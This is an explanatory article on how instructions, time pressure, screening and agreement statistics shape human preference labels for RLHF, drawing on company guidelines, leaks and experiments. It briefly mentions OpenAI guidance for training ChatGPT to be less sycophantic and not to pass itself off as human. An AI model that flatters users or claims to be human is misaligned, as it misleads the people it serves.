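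Some of the rules cover false statements that annotators might not otherwise penalize, such as a claim to have taken an action in the real world. The researchers consulted an in-house legal expert on the wording of the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that some requirements remain ambiguous.

Annotators still need judgment when they have a list of rules. Sparrow must not offer medical advice, but it may discuss general questions about medicine, so annotators have to decide whether a response counts as advice or general discussion.

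### One pair of answers in three programs

A user with a twisted, swollen ankle asks what to do. Answer A is a single sentence recommending a doctor. Answer B is a friendly, detailed guide to resting, icing and wrapping the ankle, but it calls the injury a mild sprain without basis and promises it will heal within three days.

| Task | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | B wins | Helpfulness comes first |
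| InstructGPT, final evaluation | A wins | B is less truthful, and the domain is high-stakes |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | B probably wins | B is more helpful, though a veto on false statements would favor A |
| Anthropic, red-team | A probably wins | B is more harmful |
| Sparrow, overall preference | B probably wins | B offers more help |
| Sparrow, rule against medical advice | Only B breaks the rule | B offers a diagnosis and treatment |
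| Sparrow, rule on addressing the user's question | A may break the rule | A barely answers |

These results, predicted from the instructions, show that annotators could agree on every fact about the two answers and still label them differently. If a developer pooled the labels without recording which task each came from, the split would make the answers look nearly equal in quality.

The subject of the question matters too. If the user had asked about a wine stain and B had slightly exaggerated how quickly it would come out, OpenAI's exception would have applied and B would have won the final evaluation as well.

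### More recent instructions

Much of what is public about newer instructions comes from leaks. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes guides that OpenAI gave to contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. A reviewer reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several responses.

In one guide, OpenAI defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm." The definition doesn't rank these qualities, so it leaves unclear how annotators should rate a warm answer that contains an error. Other documents cover training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

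The summary of intent could explain some disagreements. One reviewer might think the user with the twisted ankle wants first aid, while another thinks the user wants to know whether the injury is serious. They could then rate the same answers differently while applying the same standard. A developer could check for this by comparing the interpretations they wrote down. The critiques might also reveal that a reviewer follows a rule, such as rejecting any response with a factual mistake. A record of only which answer won would not show a reviewer's interpretation or rule.

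The guidelines for Google's contractors can be even more explicit. For a Guardian investigation, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies people to rate Google's AI products. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts the investigation in full. One worker described the job as comparing two responses, choosing the one that best fit the guidelines, and rating it for violations.

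Bansal also saw an April 2025 guideline under which a response that repeats hate speech or other harmful material from the user's prompt is not a safety violation, provided the model didn't generate the material itself. One worker said the model previously could not use racial slurs at all. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed.

If that worker's account is right, the same response could be a violation at the start of the year and acceptable by April. An annotator who followed the guidelines perfectly would appear inconsistent. The version of the guidelines is hidden context unless the developer records it with each label.

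### What pushes annotators toward their own rules

Annotators may add rules of their own when they don't have time to do everything the instructions require. One GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that the limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, although the work included reading, fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words. At 250 words a minute, reading two such responses takes four minutes, which leaves 11 minutes for everything else, compared with 26 under the old limit. An annotator might reasonably spend those 11 minutes on the claims that are easiest to check.

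Time limits have sometimes been much tighter. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews, Google's contractors had to apply convoluted instructions to some tasks in as little as three minutes.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* suggests that such complaints extend beyond one company. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, wrote the report with the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. More than half of the workers who received an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

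The union campaigns for better conditions, so it has an interest in these results. The survey also covers several kinds of data work and measures workers' opinions about their tasks, not the accuracy of their labels. It is reasonable evidence that many workers feel rushed and unprepared, but it doesn't establish that they use shortcuts as a result.

Piece rates add to the pressure. About half of Anthropic's regular annotators came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which paid them by the task. The rest came from Upwork, where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues note that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations. The Mechanical Turk annotators usually supplied 80% to 85% of the regular group's comparisons each week.

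Developers can reduce some of this pressure. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes DeepMind guidelines that call for testing instructions on a small group first and using the results to set realistic times and pay. DeepMind also barred its research teams from rejecting large batches of work without a reason. Such rejections can cost workers their wages and lower their ratings.

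#### Screening by agreement

OpenAI selected InstructGPT's annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75% for rankings and for flagging sensitive content. This helps find people who understand the task, but it can also admit people who use a shortcut. If the researchers preferred the longer answer in 76 of 100 test pairs, an applicant who always chose the longer answer would meet the cutoff, while a careful applicant who agreed with them on 74 would fall just short. OpenAI's other tests, which included writing answers to sensitive prompts, might screen out the applicant who used the shortcut.

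DeepMind gave Sparrow's annotators five to ten practice tasks, with the researchers' answers and explanations. It then used data only from people who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. Glaese and colleagues chose check questions whose answers should be clear to anyone who understood the task, so the checks are less likely to exclude people for reasonable disagreement.

Anthropic mostly judged annotators by the quality of their writing. Bai and colleagues had tried asking annotators to review each other's conversations, but found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Selecting annotators for agreement would have favored those who kept to easy topics.

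Agreement can also be enforced after labeling. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed met to resolve their differences. One worker told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Two labels that match after such a meeting are not independent evidence, and both may reflect one person's rule.

#### Tasks outside the annotator's expertise

Google once allowed contractors to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Android Authority cites coding and math as examples from the old guideline. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that Google then told them not to skip such prompts. They had to review the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if essential information was missing or if it contained harmful material that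 required a special consent form.

Suppose a contractor without medical training compares two answers about a rare heart condition. One is correct but dense, and the other is clear but recommends the wrong treatment. If the contractor follows the instruction to rate only the parts they understand, they will probably choose the clear answer, because they are labeling by a rule that leaves out accuracy on a question where it is especially important.

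If Google recorded only the overall rating, the wrong treatment would appear to be the better answer. The contractor's note could prevent this, because Google could then use the rating as evidence about clarity and send the medical question to someone else.

Google told Bansal that these ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. The GlobalLogic accounts are therefore evidence about the conditions in which people judge AI outputs, but they don't prove that faulty labels entered a reward model's training data.

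*OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) summarizes a 404 Media report that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. If an annotator submits a language model's rating, the label doesn't reflect the annotator's opinion and may not reflect the developer's guidelines either.

### Is following a rule a fault?

The answer depends on what annotators are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles.

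Under the extension model, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to review. The right label is the one the developer would have given, so it makes sense to select annotators who agree with the developer and to overrule them when they don't. An annotator does the job well by following the guideline, and a personal rule that leads to a different answer is a fault, even if the annotator sincerely believes in it.

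Under the evidence model, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't already know. For a factual question, such as what drug dose is safe, the developer needs people with relevant knowledge, and a rule is good if it leads to accurate answers. Shared rules reduce the benefit of asking several annotators. If nine annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine follow the same rule, and that rule is right 70% of the time, their majority is also right only 70% of the time.

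Annotators' labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for instance about whether a joke is offensive. If many people in that community reject any joke containing a slur, the developer needs to know that. But if annotators adopted a rule only to save time, or because a guideline required it, their labels would hide what people think.

Under the authority model, annotators have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. If they sincerely believe that a chatbot should never lie, they may vote against every answer that contains a lie, and the developer shouldn't remove them for disagreeing with it or with each other. Their judgments about harm must still reflect a reasonable idea of harm. They also have this authority only if they are a random or representative group, which an ordinary team of contractors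 usually isn't.

These roles give different verdicts on the three sources of rules: guidelines, shortcuts and convictions.

| Annotator's role | Rule from a guideline | Shortcut to save effort | Personal conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Correct | Acceptable if it gives the developer's answer | Acceptable if it gives the developer's answer |
| Giving evidence about facts | Good if accurate | Good if accurate | Good if accurate |
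| Giving evidence about a community's views | Hides those views | Hides those views | Part of the evidence |
| Holding authority | Replaces the annotators' decision | Weakens the claim that they decided | Legitimate |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's program fits the evidence model, since its annotators interpreted the main terms for themselves.

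Coyne also places Sparrow under the evidence model, because whether an answer breaks a stated rule looks like an objective question. That classification is less convincing, since DeepMind wrote the rules, taught annotators with its own answers, and excluded people who failed its checks, all of which fit the extension model. It seems more accurate to call Sparrow a mix, in which the developer decides what counts as a fault and annotators provide evidence about whether it occurred. Coyne allows this mix when the developer's own aim is to track an independent fact.

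A developer that claims to give the public authority, but removes annotators who disagree with the developer, still makes the decisions while appearing to share responsibility for them. Vague instructions can lead annotators to take on different roles without anyone noticing. When OpenAI asked whether an output was "harmless," one person might have applied company policy, another their own view, and a third what they thought most people would say. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree, but doesn't test this with an experiment.

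OpenAI's survey of its annotators doesn't rule out this explanation. All 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but people can find the same instruction clear and understand it differently, and the survey was voluntary. A better test would change the role described in the instructions and see whether the labels change.

Coyne recommends dividing the work by subject instead of choosing one role for everything. In the twisted ankle example, people with medical training could judge whether three days is a realistic recovery time, the developer could decide how friendly the answer should sound, and the public might decide whether a chatbot should give medical advice at all. Someone would still have to decide how much each judgment counts when they conflict, and Coyne points out that this raises the same question of whose judgment should prevail.

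## Experiments that change the labeling instructions

A developer can measure how much instructions affect labels by giving different versions to different annotators and comparing how they label the same items. Researchers have run several such experiments, mostly with social media posts, photographs, translations and summaries. Few of the experiments involve chatbot answers, but this method can separate the effect of an instruction from that of the material.

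### A personal view or a stated standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labeling. In descriptive labeling, annotators give their own view, which suits a researcher studying what people find hateful. In prescriptive labeling, they apply a standard someone else wrote, which suits a company enforcing its content policy.

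If annotators are applying a standard, disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. If they are giving their own views, disagreement may come from a difference of opinion or a mistake, and the labels don't show which.

The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and all three labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" One of these two had detailed guidelines, and the other had only a short definition of hate speech.

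| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning complete agreement. Only the detailed guidelines raised it. Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their own views, and the posts that divided one group weren't systematically different from those that divided the other. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to fall back on their own opinions. A developer who asks annotators for the more "harmless" answer and gives them only a definition may therefore be collecting opinions unintentionally.

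The experiment measured whether annotators agreed with each other, not whether they applied the guidelines correctly. If a guideline for comparing answers raised agreement in the same way, a reward model would learn larger score gaps even though the answers hadn't changed.

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) found a smaller rise in agreement when annotators used a more formal rule. Under this rule, a tweet is toxic only if it openly targets another person or group and is at least mildly aggressive. Annotators judge aggression from a table of points, with one point for a slur or insult and half a point for an intensifier such as a rhetorical question. The rule is noncompensatory, because no amount of aggression makes a tweet toxic if it doesn't openly target someone else. A tweet that swears about the writer's own mistake or attacks another person only by implication is therefore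 not toxic.

Two annotators labeled 400 tweets without these criteria, and two others labeled the same tweets with them. Kappa was 0.52 for the pair without the criteria and 0.75 for the pair with them, but only 0.29 to 0.40 between members of different pairs. The criteria seem to have both reduced random errors and changed which tweets the annotators counted as toxic.

This experiment had only two annotators in each condition, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with 60. The pair without criteria was a marketing student and a linguistics student, while the other pair was two linguistics students with training. The trained pair's shared background could explain part of their agreement. It could also explain part of the difference between the pairs, since the linguistics student without criteria agreed with the trained pair more often than the marketing student did.

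### Asking what is there or whether it breaks a rule

A developer might try to get consistent labels by splitting a rule into simple questions of fact and computing the verdict from the answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people for the verdict.

The researchers wrote four short codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 people labeled every item in each of two conditions.

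1. In the first condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person had found any of them.
2. In the second condition, people read the code and said whether the item violated it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

The researchers call the resulting labels descriptive and normative. "Fact labels" and "violation labels" are clearer names here, because "descriptive labeling" already means asking annotators for their personal views.

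The fact labels implied more violations than the other kind of label in all four settings. If people applied rules mechanically, the two kinds would match apart from chance differences. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was higher with the fact labels by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

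Suppose 12 out of 20 people describe a dog as large, but only 8 out of 20 say it breaks a rule against large dogs. A developer who follows the majority would exclude the dog using the fact labels and admit it using the violation labels.

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the fact labels. Someone who wrongly reports each of three features 5% of the time will wrongly report at least one of them 14% of the time. But that can't explain the whole gap, because people judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

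The two conditions produced significantly different labels for 3.5% of the comments but 37.8% of the meals. The share was 63% among meals for which at least 20% of the fact labels differed from the majority.

#### Does context explain the gap?

People who had read the code also knew what the judgment was for. "High skin exposure" might mean one thing for an office and another for a party. To test this explanation, the researchers added a condition in which people answered the factual questions after learning the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

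Violation labels still differed significantly from fact labels on average, and for up to half of the contentious items. The added context did not significantly change the fact labels for meals and dogs. For comments, it increased the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

Two smaller checks ruled out other explanations. It made no significant difference whether people judged the violation before or after reporting the features, or whether the researchers asked about compliance instead of violation.

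Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a mistaken finding of violation could harm someone, while a mistaken description only gets a fact wrong. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment didn't vary the harm. Researchers could test it directly by telling some annotators that a violation leads to a warning and others that the owner must give up the dog.

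#### Models trained on each kind of label

The researchers then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested how well the models predicted people's judgments about violations. Models trained on fact labels were less accurate and produced more false positives. The average loss of accuracy was equivalent to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

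For comments, switching from fact labels to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. These results varied considerably between training runs, so the comparison is rough.

All of these figures treat the violation labels as correct. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how people judge. But if whoever wrote the dog rule wants to exclude every large dog, people's leniency is an error, and the fact labels may be closer to what that person wants.

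### How guidelines and judgment fit together

Detailed guidelines made annotators agree much more often, yet people who read a rule didn't simply apply it to the facts. Both can be true because agreement is measured between people who received the same instructions, so it can't detect a shift that affects all of them.

Suppose everyone asked whether a dog is large sets the cutoff at 25 kg, and everyone asked whether the dog breaks the rule sets the cutoff at 30 kg. Annotators within each group agree perfectly, but the two groups label every dog between 25 and 30 kg differently.

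The codes about dogs and meals were also much less detailed than the successful hate speech guidelines. Like a short definition, they left the annotator to interpret words such as "large". A more detailed code could replace "large" with a limit of 25 kg, but an annotator with only a photograph would still have to estimate the dog's weight, and might estimate low to avoid finding a violation.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators have to fill with their own judgment. How much judgment they need can vary within one task. In the two parts of Hou's rule, kappa was 0.84 for aggression, which annotators scored from a table, and 0.59 for whether a tweet targeted someone, which often requires interpretation. Raw agreement exceeded 90% on both.

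Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both kinds of hate speech question are factual, because neither asks whether someone has violated a policy. That is debatable, since asking whether a post "meets the criteria" is close to asking for a verdict, though it doesn't suggest any consequences.

An experiment could settle more of this by combining the two designs, giving annotators either a short or a detailed code and asking them either about the facts or about violations. If the gap between the two kinds of labels disappeared under the detailed code, vague wording would be the likely cause. If it remained, that would suggest that people apply even precise rules leniently.

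The earlier examples of an annotator with a veto assumed that the annotator first decides whether an answer contains dangerous advice and rejects it if it does. A real annotator might be reluctant to call a borderline passage dangerous when the rest of the answer is excellent. The annotator would sincerely report having followed the veto, even though the answer's merits had influenced whether they thought it applied. None of these experiments tests for that.

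### Marking errors one at a time

Developers can also ask annotators to list specific faults or contents, then calculate a score from those lists. Researchers in translation and summarization have compared this approach with asking for an overall rating.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark at most five errors in each segment of text and classify each by type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyze.

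The translators found the errors, and the researchers decided how to weigh them against each other. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. An annotator who compares two translations has to weigh the errors personally, and the developer never sees the weights.

The study covered ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, most of them from a 2020 machine translation competition. Some were by human translators. The table gives their ranks out of ten under each method.

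| Human translation | Competition's ranking | Crowd workers, overall rating | Professionals, overall rating | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, first | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, second | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Error marking and overall ratings by professionals both changed the competition's ranking substantially. The two methods put the machine translations in almost the same order, with one swap in German and one tie in English. Crowd workers and professionals used the same scale for their overall ratings, which suggests that expertise explains more of the change than error marking does. But the professionals also supplied three ratings per segment, compared with one from the crowd workers.

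Linguists had produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as possible. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers ranked it low because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. If so, the crowd workers were using a shortcut that expertise may help raters avoid, and a different form wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

The two professional methods agreed less about individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5. A reward model learns from individual outputs, so this disagreement could matter more to a developer than the nearly identical rankings.

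*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that pairs of annotators marking errors had an agreement of 0.584 for German and 0.412 for English, and describes both as significantly better than agreement on overall ratings. Even so, the professionals differed in severity. The strictest German annotator deducted 23% more points than average, and the most lenient deducted 15% fewer. One annotator often used the category for awkward style, which another hardly used.

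#### Facts in a summary

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) reduced the annotator's task further. The researchers split a reference summary of a news article into short statements, each with one fact, and annotators checked whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. Annotators also rated summaries from 1 to 5 in three other ways: without seeing the article, after reading it, and by comparison with the reference summary.

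| System | Without the article | With the article | Against the reference | Share of facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% |

GPT-3 ranks first when annotators judge summaries against the article and last when they check individual facts against the reference. It also ranks last when they give an overall rating against the reference, and both reference-based methods put all four systems in the same order. The ranking therefore changed because annotators compared the summaries with the reference instead of the article, not because they checked facts one by one.

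Itemizing did make annotators agree much more. Alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.76 when annotators checked facts and 0.27 when they gave overall ratings against the reference, though the two figures come from different samples. Alpha was 0.22 when annotators rated summaries after reading the article.

Reading the article seems to have had little influence on those ratings. Annotators ranked the four systems in the same order whether or not they had seen it. Across 12 systems, including BART and BRIO, ratings made with the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings made without it and at 0.88 with summary length. A preference for longer summaries could produce this pattern, though longer summaries may also contain more useful information.

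The fact checks are also limited because they score summaries by their similarity to a single reference summary. Annotators who had read the article rated the reference summaries lower than those from any of the four systems. High agreement about which facts match therefore doesn't show that those were the right facts to include.

### When a checklist misses the difference

Checking facts works well when researchers can list in advance everything they want to measure, but professional writing is harder to break into such a list. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against direct comparisons on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief.

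For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality, using prompts that asked for different degrees of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. Fifty-one practicing lawyers then evaluated the answers. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared the same kinds of answers in pairs.

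| | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer comes out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with intended ranking, averaged over tasks | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Direct comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubrics did and took less than half the time. The rubrics' main weakness seems to be that they rarely distinguished between the quality levels. Answers of different quality received the same points on a given criterion in about three-quarters of comparisons. If two answers both mention everything on the list, the better argued one earns no extra points.

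The better answers also tended to be longer. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality answer in some pairs to reverse which answer was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. That is about 11 of the 16.9 points by which the lawyers beat chance, leaving about 6 points not associated with length. The rubrics beat chance by 4.2 points.

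These remaining advantages aren't directly comparable, because the estimate doesn't adjust the rubric scores for length. The length effect may not all be bias, since a thorough legal answer may need more words. But a lawyer who just chose the longer answer would have matched the intended ranking fairly often, and quickly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts like this may explain part of the time saved.

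The intended ranking came from the researchers' prompts, which emphasized depth and nuance, while the rubrics also covered structure and required content. A rubric could therefore fail to recover the ranking and still measure something a law firm cares about.

### Do better instructions make better reward models?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, though it didn't hold the items fixed. The same annotators labeled three sets of response pairs, each under different conditions. The researchers then trained a reward model with each set and averaged its scores over several benchmarks.

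| Training data | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | |
| With labels made without guidance | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With labels made using guidelines for each item | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With labels made using the full procedure and tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model had written the guidelines for each item, along with a description of what a user would probably want. In the full procedure, annotators also followed rules for each type of task and could use tools. For example, they had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run code to see whether it worked.

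Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The guidelines' 0.7-point gain over unguided labels is only slightly larger than that. The full procedure's advantage is much too large for differences between the sets to explain.

The experiment can't show whether the extra rules or the tools were responsible. Tools are a plausible explanation because they make hidden qualities easier to check. For example, an annotator who can run two programs has less reason to choose the one with neater comments.

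### Teaching annotators to fit the formula

A developer could teach people to choose in the way the formula assumes, instead of finding a formula that matches how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle drives across a grid.

Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. The researchers taught participants these values, then asked them to compare short sections of two routes. The researchers considered two main ways to judge a section. One adds up the points it earned. The other, called regret, measures how many points its decisions wasted compared with the best possible play.

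Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. Route B goes three moves toward the destination, for a total of −3. Someone adding up points prefers A, but someone judging by regret prefers B. Route A leaves the vehicle nine moves from the destination and wastes 5 points overall, while B wastes none.

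The researchers tried to steer people's choices toward one method or the other in three ways:

- They displayed each section's total points or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number.
- They taught participants to calculate one of these numbers and use it to choose.
- They changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage adding up points, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage judging by regret.

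They then checked whether the target formula predicted people's choices better than it predicted a control group's. They also used the formula to learn a reward from the choices, and tested how often that reward led to nearly optimal driving.

| Intervention | Target | Did choices fit the target better? | Driving with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Total points | Yes | Better |
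| Showing the number | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training | Total points | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Total points | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No clear change | Better |
| Changing the question | Total points | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

Showing the number worked well but isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward. Training worked within the same game. When participants moved to a new game with different rewards, training them to add up points still had an effect, but training them to judge by regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired the participants trained to do it, who did report more trouble concentrating.

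Making choices fit the formula better didn't always improve the learned reward. People trained to add up points did so more consistently, but the reward learned from their choices led to worse driving than the reward learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to poor identifiability, meaning the choices didn't sufficiently narrow down which reward had produced them. As with the annotator who never varies, choices can closely follow the assumed pattern and still leave out information the developer needs.

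The question had less predictable effects in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked some participants "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. This didn't significantly shift their choices toward that standard but did shift them toward the regret standard, so a developer can't assume that annotators will interpret a new question as intended.

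Apart from the experiment that displayed the number, each condition had only nine or ten participants. The statistical tests compared individual choices, many by the same person, so they may overstate how certain the results are. The researchers note that the differences between these formulas largely disappear when people compare single chatbot answers, as they do in most language model training. The methods could matter more for long conversations or tasks with many steps. Nobody taught the participants to give up a veto or a shortcut such as choosing by length, so the experiments don't show whether people can be trained to do so.

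### When the annotator is a language model

Developers can test instructions on a language model much more cheaply than on people. *CheckEval* (Lee, 2025) divided broad criteria into yes-or-no questions and gave them to 12 models. On average, agreement between the models rose by 0.45, and their scores varied less. Itemizing criteria seems to make language models more consistent with each other, as it did for people checking summaries.

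*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more detailed instructions also produce better training data. A Llama model scored answers from 0 to 9 using six different prompts. With the simplest prompt, it scored one answer at a time. The other prompts presented two answers together, with or without guidelines and a request for an explanation. The researchers turned each set of scores into preference pairs and used direct preference optimization to train the same starting model on each set of pairs.

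| Prompt for the annotator model | Trained model's average score |
|---|---|
| No training on these labels | 34.0 |
| One answer, no guidelines | 43.5 |
| Two answers, no guidelines | 41.5 |
| Two answers, general guidelines | 41.3 |
| Two answers, explanation | 41.8 |
| Two answers, general guidelines and explanation | 41.2 |
| Two answers, detailed guidelines and explanation | 40.3 |

General guidelines made almost no difference. Replacing them with detailed guidelines for each task lowered the average by 0.9 points. The largest difference between neighboring conditions, about 2 points, came from scoring answers separately instead of in pairs, a change unrelated to how complicated the guidelines were.

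He et al. suggest that a detailed checklist restricts what the annotator model considers. But language models wrote the detailed guidelines, so the result could also mean that those guidelines were poor. The result doesn't show that expert-written guidelines would have the same effect.

Three of the five benchmarks in the average (MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard) use another language model to judge the answers, so they might favor training data that a language model had labeled in a similar way. On LiveBench, which checks answers against known solutions, the simplest prompt still did best, with 26.4 points against 23.8 for the detailed guidelines. The starting model had scored 24.3 before this training, so training on the detailed labels slightly lowered its LiveBench score.

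## What agreement and repeated labels reveal

Several of the experiments on instructions treated agreement between annotators as a sign of better labels, and some developers use it to decide whom to hire. But people can agree or disagree for many reasons, and the usual statistics don't distinguish between them. A developer can separate some of these reasons by asking the same annotators to label the same items again.

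### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for harmful content. Each flags ten, and five of the answers are flagged by both. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so they agree on 90% of the answers.

Most of this agreement could arise by chance, because both annotators rarely flag anything. If each flagged 10% of the answers at random, both would flag 1% of them and neither would flag 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators get from chance toward complete agreement:

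κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, kappa calculates chance from each annotator's own label frequencies. Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's labels and compares disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The annotators disagree on 10% of the answers. Two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45. Alpha also works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with rating scales on which a near miss should count as partial agreement.

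Both statistics give odd results when one label is very common. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items met a quality requirement. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa was 0.

Preference comparisons usually avoid this problem. If software randomizes which output appears first, each annotator picks the first one about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus 1. Agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, and the PreferRead annotators' alpha of 0.25 would correspond to roughly 63% agreement.

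### Two perfectly consistent annotators with a kappa of zero

One annotator always picks the shorter answer, and another always picks the one with sources. Exactly one answer in each pair has sources, and in half the pairs that answer is also the shorter one. The annotators agree on those pairs and disagree on the rest. Their agreement is 50% and their kappa is 0, the same as expected if both had chosen at random.

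If the annotators label the same pairs again next week, the two who follow rules will repeat every label, while the coin tossers will repeat only half of theirs. A developer should discard the coin tossers' labels. The rule followers' labels show clearly what each of them looks for, even though their kappa is no better than the coin tossers'.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

If annotators differ only by random error around one shared judgment, as the plain Bradley-Terry model assumes, then each of them picks output A over output B with the same probability p every time they label the pair. Two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both pick A plus the chance that both pick B. One annotator who labels the pair twice gives the same answer both times with this same probability, so repeat agreement should equal inter-annotator agreement.

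If p varies from one annotator to another, repeat agreement is higher. In a large team, the excess for each pair is

repeat agreement − inter-annotator agreement = 2 × (variance of p across annotators).

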